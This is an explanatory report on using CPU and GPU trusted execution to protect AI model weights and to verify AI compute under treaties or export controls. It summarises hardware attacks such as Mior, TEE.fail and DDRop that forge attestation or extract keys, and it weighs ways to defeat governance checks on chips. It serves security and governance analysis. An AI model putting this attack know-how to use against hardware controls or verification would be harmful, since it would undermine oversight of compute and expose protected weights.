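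The attack required control of the host's software but no physical access, and it could take place after attestation. The company's key server would have correctly confirmed that debugging was off and released the weights before the operator turned debugging on. Intel (2026) rated the group of flaws as high severity and released corrected TDX modules in February 2026.

Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google made public in November 2026, leaks much less data. A hypervisor can use it to recover values that an AMD processor has left in its cache. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team recovered a CVM's saved register values and, from a test CVM, a disk-encryption key. They had modified the test CVM to pause while the key was in its registers, but they say a real attacker could reach the same moment without that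 modification.

Registers are too small to hold a model's weights, but they can hold the key to an encrypted disk, and that key is enough to expose weights stored on the disk. *SKYFALL* traces the leak partly to gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier group of flaws. AMD has issued new microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions.

### When the operator can alter memory or execution

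An attacker who can write to the CVM's memory could modify the company's own driver to copy out the weights or send the GPU a different program. The encrypted link does not prevent this, because the driver encrypts the data after the attacker has changed it.

Old data get past the link's protection in the same way. The GPU rejects an old message that the operator puts in the bounce buffer, because the message count is wrong. But if the operator restores an old block of weights in private memory, the driver encrypts that block under the next count and the GPU accepts it as new.

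The launch measurement would not reveal the change, because the CPU took that measurement before the attack. Some attacks also replace the stored measurement, so the CPU puts a genuine signature on a false report.

#### Mior

Mior, also made public in November 2026, alters a CVM's memory and falsifies its measurement. The attack takes place as SEV-SNP starts, while AMD's security processor is filling in the reverse map table. *Mior* (2026) calls the attack software-only. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the server's start-up firmware), as well as a PCIe device such as a graphics card.

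Under the attack, SEV-SNP starts without reporting an error, but part of the table is not set up, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor can then change the records of who owns each page. Researchers at ETH Zurich used this to turn on debugging in a CVM configured to prohibit it, then read and wrote its memory, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they gave a malicious CVM the measurement of a harmless one, so its attestation reports described the harmless software.

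The team ran Mior on only one processor model, the EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation. They think the two previous generations may also be vulnerable but could not test them. Ciphertext hiding, an option that prevents a hypervisor from reading CVM memory even in encrypted form, did not stop the attack.

The attack falls within AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP, because AMD tells customers not to trust the BIOS. AMD lists corrected SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the full platform update in December.

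#### Altering execution without writing to memory

AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a flaw that lets a malicious hypervisor on one thread of a processor core corrupt the stack pointer of a CVM on the core's other thread. The stack pointer is used to find a program's working data and the place to continue after a function ends, so the CVM may run the wrong code even though its program is unchanged in memory. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, list the resulting attack, StackWarp, among those that can take over a CVM's control flow or corrupt its data.

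AMD has released mitigations and rates the flaw as low severity. As with the IDE flaws, the rating is low partly because the attacker needs privileges that the operator already has.

#### What direct access would add

With TDISP, the GPU would read an altered block directly from private memory. IDE would deliver the block without detecting the alteration, because it checks only for changes made on the link.

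The attacker might also redirect the GPU's memory accesses to the wrong block. On AMD servers, the IOMMU checks a device's requests against the reverse map table, which Mior corrupts. On Intel servers, the GPU would share the CVM's secure page tables, and the DDRop hardware attack has placed false entries in such tables. In both designs, the same structure would protect the CPU's and the GPU's memory accesses, so corrupting it could misdirect both.

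### When the attestation key leaks

An attacker cannot use an extracted attestation key to read memory, so if the company's CVM is already running on a sound machine, its weights and program are still protected. But the weights are exposed the next time the company releases them.

If the host CPU's protection fails, an attacker can forge the CPU's attestation report and relay a genuine GPU report with it. The key server then encrypts the key to the model weights for the attacker. The machine that receives the key doesn't need a TEE and can run any program.

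An attacker who extracts the key from one CPU can threaten many customers. If the company's key server accepts any genuine CPU with current firmware, the key from any such CPU is enough, and the attacker could buy a machine to get one.

Key extraction is also harder to recover from than a falsified measurement. A machine vulnerable to Mior still has to sign with a key for the firmware version it actually runs, so a verifier can reject it by requiring a newer version. But an attacker who has the underlying secret can put any version in the report.

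TDISP would not help, because the verifier still learns about the machine from the CPU's report.

#### The root secret of AMD's Milan processors

The scheme that ties AMD's signing keys to firmware versions, slightly simplified, starts with a root secret *s*₂₅₅ that AMD fuses into each chip. A hash function *H*, which nobody can practically reverse, produces each lower value:

sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware with version number *v* receives a value derived from *s*ᵥ, and the signing key depends on that value. An attacker who breaks version 3 can compute the values for versions 2 and 1 by hashing again, but cannot compute the value for version 4. An attacker who obtains the root secret can derive every other value.

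Shen and Qin extracted the root secret from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP, using software alone. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard. One flaw, MilanLaunchy, lets the attacker run code on AMD's security processor. A second, BadFuse, exposes the secret because the chip does not properly protect the relevant fuses from writes. With the secret, an attacker can forge valid attestation reports for any firmware version.

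AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls MilanLaunchy a "legacy attack" that the company mitigated in 2021 and that modern firmware prevents. AMD told the BadFuse researchers that its internal expert saw no need for action because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy.

AMD's fix protects the company only if the operator never ran the old firmware, and the company cannot check this. The operator chooses which firmware the server starts, and Shen and Qin report that the chip's permanent boot code cannot refuse an old version. The operator could start the old firmware, extract the secret, and then reinstall current firmware. The signatures would look the same as those of a sound machine.

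### Why memory encryption is weak on the bus

Other attacks target the wires between the CPU and its memory chips. Everything that crosses this memory bus is encrypted, but Intel and AMD both use deterministic encryption, which means that the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. For a 16-byte block of plaintext *P*, Intel's method, AES-XTS, gives:

C = AES_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

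The value *T* depends on a second secret key and the block's address. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next. By contrast, AES-GCM on the link to the GPU includes a counter that makes every message different.

Someone watching the bus can therefore tell when a value returns to an address, without knowing what the value is. If a program chooses among a few known values according to a secret, the observer can build a dictionary that matches each ciphertext to its plaintext and use it to identify the choices. Cryptographic signing is vulnerable because it can involve such choices at every step.

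Model weights are much less exposed to this method. A 16-byte block holds eight two-byte weights, and an observer who does not already know them has no dictionary to look them up in. Obtaining a key is a more practical way to get the weights.

Without a counter, the memory also lacks freshness, the guarantee that a read returns the latest value written. An old ciphertext still decrypts correctly at its original address, so the CPU cannot detect that it is old. Encryption that used a protected counter for each piece of memory would solve both problems, but the CPU would have to store and check all those counters.

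Intel once offered stronger protection on ordinary PCs, where its Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older TEE that isolates a single program, protected memory against replay. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports that Intel moved to deterministic encryption on servers to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

### Four attacks on the memory bus

Researchers have exploited these weaknesses with interposers, in this case small circuit boards between the CPU and a memory module. Some interposers only record traffic, while others change what reaches the memory. The type of memory also matters, because current servers use DDR5 and older ones use DDR4:

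| Attack | Made public | Memory | Reads or alters | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | Reads | Secrets from Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Alters | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Reads | Attestation keys from Intel servers; signing keys from AMD CVMs |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Alters | Control of TDX CVMs and forged measurements |

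Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) links the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks to Intel's third-generation Xeon servers. Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same memory while the server is running, so Intel's and AMD's start-up checks do not detect it. Its discoverers say the attack "exposes the fundamental limits" of current memory encryption (The Hacker News, 2025). DDR5 blocks this particular method because it sends memory commands in a different format.

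#### TEE.fail

Earlier research put the cost of equipment for observing a memory bus at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues observed the bus on DDR5 servers for less than $1,000 using second-hand parts, so a hobbyist with access to the server could afford the attack.

The researchers tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 systems. On Intel, both SGX and TDX depend on one Intel-signed program that certifies a machine's attestation keys. The researchers extracted that program's own key by observing encrypted traffic during a single signing operation. They could then create their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report without using a TEE.

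The machine was fully updated, and Intel's verification system gave it the highest trust status, "UpToDate". The system gave the same status to reports that the team had forged. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed at about 15 minutes and says that one accepted TDX report contained nonsensical measurements.

The team then tested Nvidia's confidential computing with Phala's dstack, software that runs packaged applications in TDX and can also attest a GPU. A forged TDX report let them present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a host for programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while the GPU work ran outside any TEE.

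The experiment is the strongest practical evidence that a GPU's attestation report cannot substitute for a secure host. It did not require breaking the GPU. The report was genuine, but it described a GPU in another machine.

On AMD, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a CVM. OpenSSL's code was designed to keep its timing from revealing secrets, but the ciphertext still revealed them. AMD's ciphertext hiding was on, but it only prevents the hypervisor from reading the encrypted memory, and an interposer on the bus can still capture it.

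The AMD result is a failure to keep private memory secret, since the keys belonged to software in the CVM and not to the chip. It is still a serious threat to the company, because the CVM's private key, which decrypts the key server's message, is a similar kind of target. In a separate test on SGX, the team recovered a key-exchange private key and, with it, the master key of a blockchain network.

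#### DDRop

TEE.fail only observes traffic on the memory bus, whereas DDRop blocks chosen writes to memory, so the CPU later reads the old contents as if they were current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the parts at $159. The attacker needs brief physical access to the server once, to install the device, and can do the rest through software. TEE.fail's equipment had to slow the memory down, which made the attack easier to notice, but DDRop works at full speed.

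On TDX, the missing writes leave false entries in the secure page tables, which let an attacker's CVM reach any physical address. The researchers used this access to switch a victim CVM into debug mode and copy its memory in plaintext. They then restored the original data, and the victim kept running with its attestation status unchanged. They also gave their own CVM the launch measurement of a trusted one, and the TDX module issued a valid report for it.

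TDX has a stronger memory setting, cryptographic integrity, that checks for tampering. It would have prevented the attack on the victim's debug mode, because the attacker's CVM and the victim use different keys. It does not prevent the forged measurement, because the attacker is altering the records of a CVM whose key is already the attacker's own. The forged measurement is the more important problem for the company's key server, which uses a report to decide whether to release the weights.

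According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers call DDRop the first attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system. The attack also works against SEV-SNP.

### What still holds on the GPU

None of these attacks extracted a key from a GPU or loaded unsigned firmware onto one. A memory interposer cannot observe the GPU's identity key or the traffic to its HBM, because neither crosses the server's memory bus.

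The weights already in the GPU may therefore remain safe, depending on the failure. If the attacker has only the CPU's attestation key, the session keys are still in an honest CVM and the GPU will not release the weights to anyone else. If the attacker can read a few registers, as with Skyfall, the weights are safe unless those registers hold a session key or another useful secret. If the attacker can freely read or alter the CVM's memory, the company should assume that the session keys, and therefore the weights on the GPU, have leaked.

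After a reset, the company can also use the same GPU with a repaired host. A flaw in an Intel or AMD processor does not require Nvidia to replace the GPU's identity or revoke its certificates.

### What the vendors say about physical attacks

Intel said in its TEE.fail announcement that the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel did not assign the attack a CVE number, which vendors and customers use to track flaws. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

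AMD has sometimes mitigated such attacks, although vendors make no promise to address issues outside their threat models. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an issue that the company considered out of scope but mitigated anyway, as an additional layer of defence.

Nertney and Mandakolathur, by contrast, list protection from interposers on both PCIe and DDR memory among Nvidia's goals, although Nvidia itself can protect only PCIe. A customer who reads only Nvidia's paper could therefore expect protection from DDR interposers, which neither CPU maker offers. TEE.fail and DDRop both exploit this lack of protection. Mior, Skyfall, and the TDX migration flaw, however, need no physical tampering, and AMD and Intel accepted responsibility for fixing them.

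### Recovery by patch, revocation or new silicon

| Remedy | What it can repair | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Flaws in firmware, microcode or the TDX module | Secrets that leaked earlier, and servers whose owners have not installed it |
| Revocation | Trust in a key that the vendor knows has leaked | Keys that an attacker has extracted without anyone noticing |
| New silicon | Memory encryption, permanent boot code and fuses | Every server that still uses the old processor |

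#### Patches

A patch works well if the verifier can see that the server has it. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) described an earlier attack on SEV-SNP that gave similar results to Mior and needed control of only the hypervisor and the start-up firmware. The researchers told AMD in August 2025, and AMD released corrected firmware in November and December, before the paper came out.

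AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the firmware version that an attestation report should show for each affected processor. An EPYC 9005 needs SEV-SNP firmware version 5 or later. The company can add this minimum to its key server's rules so that unpatched machines no longer receive the weights.

This check matters because the operator has to install the patch. Google Cloud told customers in its *Security bulletins* that it had already applied the Fabricked fix and that they did not need to do anything. A company that distrusts its operator cannot rely on such a statement and needs the version number in a signed report. For a different flaw, in microcode loading, AMD updated the SEV firmware on some platforms so that CVMs could confirm the fix through attestation.

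A current version number shows only that the server has fixes for known flaws. Mior works whether or not the Fabricked patch is installed, so a key server that followed AMD's advice exactly in early 2026 would still have released the weights to a vulnerable machine. The complete update for Mior was due to reach server makers a month after the attack became public. Until then, a cautious company could keep its weights off the affected processors.

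A patch cannot recover data that has already leaked, so the company cannot regain control of any weights the operator copied before the update. The company can change the keys that protect future versions of the model, which requires starting new CVMs and generating new key pairs.

#### Revocation

If an attacker has extracted a key, fixing the software is not enough, because signatures made with that key remain valid. The vendor can revoke the key's certificate, and verifiers that check for revocation will then reject the chip. But someone must first discover which chip's key was extracted, and the attacker has no reason to report it.

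Each Milan processor has its own root secret, so extracting one does not reveal the others. But any Milan server is suspect if its operator could have run the old firmware. AMD saw no need to act on BadFuse, and a firmware update would not change a secret fused into the chip. The safest choice for the company is to refuse all Milan servers, even though this excludes many that nobody has attacked.

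Revocation is also a poor defence against TEE.fail. Intel could revoke a key that researchers had published, but an attacker could extract another server's key by the same method. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only CPUs known to be in physically secure places, or verifying that the hardware is in a trusted data centre. Both measures check where the hardware is and leave the memory encryption unchanged.

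#### New silicon

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change its memory encryption with a microcode update, and they expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future. The researchers who discovered Battering RAM think a defence would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption. The redesign would have to restore freshness for a terabyte or more of memory without slowing the server too much, which Chuang and colleagues say needs further research.

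The BadFuse flaw also calls for hardware changes. Shen and Qin recommend error checks that would detect tampering and dedicated write protection for the fuses that hold the root secret. Neither change can be made to processors already in use, because their circuits are permanent.

In October 2026, Intel announced that it would drop SGX after its Diamond Rapids server processors and concentrate on TDX. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* lists trusted I/O and quantum-resistant cryptography among the planned additions to TDX. These could improve the connection to a GPU and the long-term security of signatures, but neither would add freshness to memory encryption. Intel will support existing SGX servers into the early 2030s, so processors with deterministic memory encryption will probably stay in data centres for years even if a better design arrives soon.

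## When the server's owner is the party being checked

A company that rents a confidential GPU from a large cloud provider relies on the hardware, on its contract, and on the fact that the provider would lose customers if caught tapping a memory bus. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), TEE designs have given up resistance to physical attacks for low overhead, so confidential cloud services depend on both the hardware vendor and the cloud operator.

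*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains why this works fairly well in practice. An attacker in a Google, Amazon or Microsoft data centre would have to get equipment past armed guards and biometric checks, install it on a live server and retrieve the results. Several people would know, and any of them could report it.

Most of this protection disappears if the verifier is checking the server's owner. A regulator may want proof that a firm kept to a limit on training, or a state may want proof that a rival is obeying a treaty. The company with the secret weights may want to run its model on a server abroad, where no court would help it.

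| | Cloud customer | Regulator, treaty partner or model owner |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the server | A provider the customer chose | The party being checked |
| What that party gains by cheating | Little, compared with the business it could lose | Stolen weights or a hidden training run |
| Time for a physical attack | As long as staff can avoid notice | As long as the owner likes |
| Who controls the guards | The provider, which wants to prevent attacks | The party that might order the attack |

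### Protecting weights on another party's server

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) comes from Intel and Manifold Labs, which rents out GPU servers belonging to anonymous owners. It describes a system meant to prove that these owners cannot read a customer's model weights or data.

Each owner downloads an encrypted disk image and starts it as a CVM, which gets the disk key from a key server after passing attestation. About every 72 minutes, the CVM answers a fresh challenge with a new quote. The data covered by the quote includes the GPUs' attestation report, so the CPU's signature binds that report to the quote.

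That signature supplies the link missing from separate reports, but an owner who has extracted a CPU attestation key could forge it.

The key server also ties each CVM to the internet address from which it first passed attestation. Patidar and colleagues say this makes it much harder to move or copy the CVM. But the address doesn't prove where the machine is, because an owner can route another machine's traffic through it. The check is therefore more useful against someone who steals the disk than against the owner.

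The system starts its GPUs in Protected PCIe mode, which leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted on Hopper servers, so an owner could also try to tap those links.

### Proving what a chip has computed

A regulator may need to know which data went into a model, or whether a reported test score is genuine, without seeing the model or the data. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking such claims, built on Intel TDX and an H100. Software in the CVM hashes the inputs, the operation and the outputs, adds the GPU's attestation token and has the CPU sign the result.

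Training data often stay on a disk that the host controls, and training software reads them in random order. An ordinary hash would change with the order, so the system uses a multiset hash, which does not. In a simplified form, it adds up the hashes *h* of the individual records *r*:

H = h(r₁) + h(r₂) + … + h(rₙ)

The CVM hashes each record as it reads it, so the host cannot substitute different data without changing the total. The system added less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

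Chantasantitam and colleagues trust the host TEE and assume that the adversary controls the rest of the host's software. They exclude memory interposers and physically swapped GPUs. These exclusions are reasonable for a firm that rents its servers from an independent provider. If the firm owns the servers, the excluded attacks are the ones it is best placed to carry out.

Such proofs also cover only the work that a firm chooses to show. Verifying a treaty would require detecting undeclared work, which is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem, assuming an adversary state determined to hide violations that involve thousands of AI chips over several months.

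In one proposal, the chips sign certificates recording which code and data produced each result. They could also keep a secure count of the certificates, so that deleting one would leave a gap. The scheme requires secure boot, which restricts a chip to approved system software. Confidential computing is useful but optional.

The host is still in the trusted base because the proposal requires secure boot on the CPUs as well as the AI chips. Baker and colleagues warn that a malicious CPU could give unlogged instructions to a compliant AI chip. They suggest that chips check one another's certificates before working together. They also doubt that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips, or of the CPUs beside them, will withstand a determined owner.

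Cooperative uses, where the participants have reason to want the system to work, are further along. For example, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined.

Scale is another obstacle. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates workload attestation as still needing research and identifies the lack of multi-GPU support as that method's main limitation. Blackwell now supports eight GPUs in one CVM, but the largest training runs use thousands.

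### Proving where a chip is

Export controls raise a narrower question, whether a chip is still in the country to which its maker sold it. A trusted server can send the chip a challenge and time the answer. Because no signal travels faster than light, an answer after time *t* puts the chip within a distance *d* of the server:

d ≤ c · t / 2

Here *c* is the speed of light. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

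The verifier also has to know which chip answered its challenge, or the owner could move the real GPU and leave a decoy behind. Current methods identify the chip by the keys used in Nvidia's confidential computing mode. If the GPU signs the challenge itself, the host only forwards messages, so the location claim need not rely on the host TEE.

Nvidia has built software to verify a GPU's location. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters story, says that the software uses the GPU's confidential-computing features and the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the confidential computing capabilities* reports that Blackwell GPUs would get the software first and that Nvidia told Reuters customers install it themselves. This suits an owner who wants to keep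 track of a fleet, but a smuggler can choose not to install the software.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported in November that it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him that the company could meet them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that the attestation already built into GPUs provides the basis for these checks.

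A GPU that supports trusted execution may still be vulnerable to its owner. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that someone with physical access might extract a GPU's key using a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. They propose identifying each GPU by small manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes parts of the chip race to update a counter, and the order in which they succeed forms the fingerprint. The verifier records the chip's responses to many random seeds before it is sold and later asks the chip to reproduce one of those responses.

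In tests on 24 H200 GPUs, the method identified the right one 98.8% of the time from a single run and every time from the better of two runs. However, each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who made the program 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of more than 4,000 kilometres. Tee and Happel recognize this weakness and have not yet tested whether fingerprints stay stable as chips age, travel or change temperature.

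### Enforcement without the host TEE

Other proposals take the host processor out of the trusted base. One puts thousands of small security blocks on the accelerator. Each block controls a piece of essential circuitry and stops working unless it regularly receives a signed licence. Ansari reports a design with 10,000 blocks of about 40,000 transistors each, which would take up less than 1% of an H100. The blocks can limit how long a chip runs, but they cannot distinguish permitted training runs from forbidden ones.

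A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, could apply more detailed rules. It places a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it monitors the chip's instructions and data. Opening the enclosure erases the device's secrets or permanently disables the chip. A hostile CPU would have to send its commands through this processor, so the host TEE is unnecessary. But the processor becomes a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would reduce speed.

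Separate monitoring hardware requires fewer changes to the chips. Baker and colleagues propose devices that record a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips, and sensors that measure power use. Both sides would inspect the devices. The verifier could then rerun parts of the declared work on a small "trusted cluster" of its own chips, while the owner controlled what information left the room. If the servers had used far more power than the declared work needed, the verifier would have grounds to investigate.

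Deception could still defeat these measurements. Ansari cites a classifier that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative clouds, but found no systematic tests against owners who disguise their work. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) later used 680 adversarial and 930 genuine power recordings from an H200.

| Proposal | Claim to be proved | Adversary | Host TEE in the trusted base? |
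|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted CVMs on rented servers | The owner cannot read the weights | Anonymous server owners | Yes |
| Signed records of training and testing | A result came from the stated model and data | Whoever controls the host's software | Yes |
| Certificates from AI chips | All large-scale work is declared and permitted | A state hiding violations | Secure boot on the CPU is; confidential computing is optional |
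| GPU fingerprints with timing | A particular chip is near a particular place | An owner who can extract keys | No |
| Licence blocks or a guarantee processor | The chip runs only as its licence or rules allow | An owner who may tamper with the chip | No |
| Network taps and power sensors | Actual use matches declared use | A state hiding violations | No |

### Valid reports from a server nobody has seen

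Suppose an owner abroad asks the company for its weights and presents fresh, valid CPU and GPU attestation reports. The firmware is current, the measurements match and no certificate has been revoked, but no inspector has ever seen the server.

| Question | What the reports establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a genuine GPU? | A key belonging to a genuine Nvidia GPU signed a fresh report | Whether the owner's CVM is using that GPU |
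| Is the right software running? | A key that Intel or AMD certified signed the expected measurement | Whether the owner has extracted that key or falsified the measurement |
| Is the memory private? | The reported settings protect it from the host's software | Whether an interposer is attached, or will be tomorrow |
| Where is the server? | Nothing | Its location, and who can open it |
| What else is the owner running? | Nothing | Any other servers, and any work outside the reported CVM |

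The CPU's report would look the same whether the server is sound or the owner forged the report with an attack such as TEE.fail. More signatures from the same CPU cannot distinguish these cases, so the company needs evidence about who has had physical access to the server.

The GPU's report is more useful by itself. Attacks on the host processor leave the GPU's identity key intact, so the report is good evidence that a particular chip still exists and works. A regulator counting exported chips could use this evidence and add a timing check to learn roughly where the chip is. The company can't rely on the report to protect the weights, because a genuine GPU will work with a false host.

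### Guards, inspections and seals

Guards protect a server from outsiders, but an owner can tell its own guards to ignore tampering. The verifier therefore needs its own people on site, or a third party that both sides trust. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Inspectors do not have to open every server. If an owner has tampered with a fraction *f* of a large fleet and inspectors examine *n* servers at random, the chance that they miss all the tampering is about:

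(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the servers were altered, 300 inspections would find at least one altered server about 95% of the time. This assumes that tampering leaves visible traces. An owner could attach an interposer, extract a key and remove the interposer before the inspectors arrive, and later reports would look the same.

Seals, sealed enclosures and cameras are meant to preserve traces of tampering between inspections. Ansari argues that AI agreements should aim for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspectors do, because no hardware can be made tamper-proof against a state. The risk of being exposed by a broken seal may be enough to deter a treaty partner. But a broken seal comes too late for a company protecting its model weights, because the server's owner may have copied them before anyone sees it.

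### Registers of approved machines

A register lists the machines a trusted party has approved. Intel's version is the Platform Ownership Endorsement. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach explain in *Mind the Gap* that a cloud provider collects an identifier from each of its CPUs and signs a statement that the machine belongs to its fleet. The CPU includes the same identifier in its attestation reports, so a verifier can check it against the endorsement. A factory reset creates a new identifier and invalidates the old endorsement.

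The endorsement describes the provider's inventory at one moment. If a dishonest data-centre operator removes an approved server, that server can keep producing valid proofs elsewhere until the endorsement expires or the provider updates its records.

When *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* appeared, Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD. The article also describes a public register run by the Proof of Cloud alliance. The alliance plans three levels of assurance, but only the lowest was operating. At that level, human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a particular machine, which does not scale well because CPUs must be checked one by one.

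### Binding a CVM to a known data centre

Rezabek and colleagues use the term Proof of Cloud for cryptographic evidence that a CVM is running in a known provider's data centre. Their design adds a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records measurements of the software a server starts. The provider certifies the TPMs in its own buildings. On a server that a customer controls down to the hypervisor, the design works as follows:

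1. As the server starts, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology measures the host software and records the results in the TPM.
2. A virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those measurements match an approved state. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public key.
3. The CVM puts a hash of the same public key in its TDX report.
4. The verifier checks both sets of evidence, their freshness and the provider's certificate.

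If the host forwards a TPM statement from another server, the key does not match the hash in the CVM's report. The verifier also compares the measurements that the TPM's and CPU's evidence have in common. A match shows that both describe the same software, while the certificate identifies the machine. Rezabek and colleagues built the system on Google Cloud with Intel TDX and proved that it resists relaying by an attacker who controls the host's software. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks the runtime measurements the system needs.

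The proof depends on the provider issuing certificates only for TPMs in its own data centres, preventing physical tampering and receiving uncompromised servers. Rezabek and colleagues argue that this trust is justified because a provider would lose more in reputation and revenue by attacking its own servers than it could gain. If the provider also runs the hypervisor, it controls the virtual TPM, so the evidence is weaker.

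These assumptions fail if the provider is the party being checked. A state-owned data centre could certify its own TPM and then attach an interposer to the server. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted outside authority could certify privately owned servers, using tamper-evident enclosures and intrusion records. This would make the design relevant to the owner abroad, but the authority would first have to inspect and seal the server. The proof also covers only the CPU's side, so software in the CVM would still have to check the GPU.

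### Uses for which these measures may be enough

Ordinary cloud customers have the strongest case for relying on these measures. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach consider existing provider endorsements sufficient when the customer has a contract with the provider. A provider can still face a secret government order or a corrupt employee, but confidential computing makes it harder for either to expose customer data. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, describing its purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive".

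Some treaty checks could also work with imperfect hardware, because a state would have to hide thousands of chips for months. Every server it altered and every employee who knew would add to the risk of discovery. Baker and colleagues recommend combining on-chip records, network taps and power sensors with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. If these methods fail for different reasons, a state that cheats has to defeat each of them separately.

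Correct results are easier to protect than secrets because a verifier can run the same job with several independent owners, and one honest owner is enough to reveal a disagreement. Sending the weights to several owners makes them harder to keep secret, because any one of the owners can leak the model.

Much of this protection does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that an owner will be able to get around both on-chip and off-chip checks until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. At $30,000 each, the nearly four million data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023 would cost about $120 billion.

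Even a good chance of catching the owner is not enough to protect the company's weights, because one successful attack on one server exposes them permanently. The company should refuse an owner who offers only attestation reports. It would have a better case for releasing the weights if the server were in a building run by someone it trusts, inside an enclosure that erases the keys when opened, though attackers could still exploit flaws that need no physical access.
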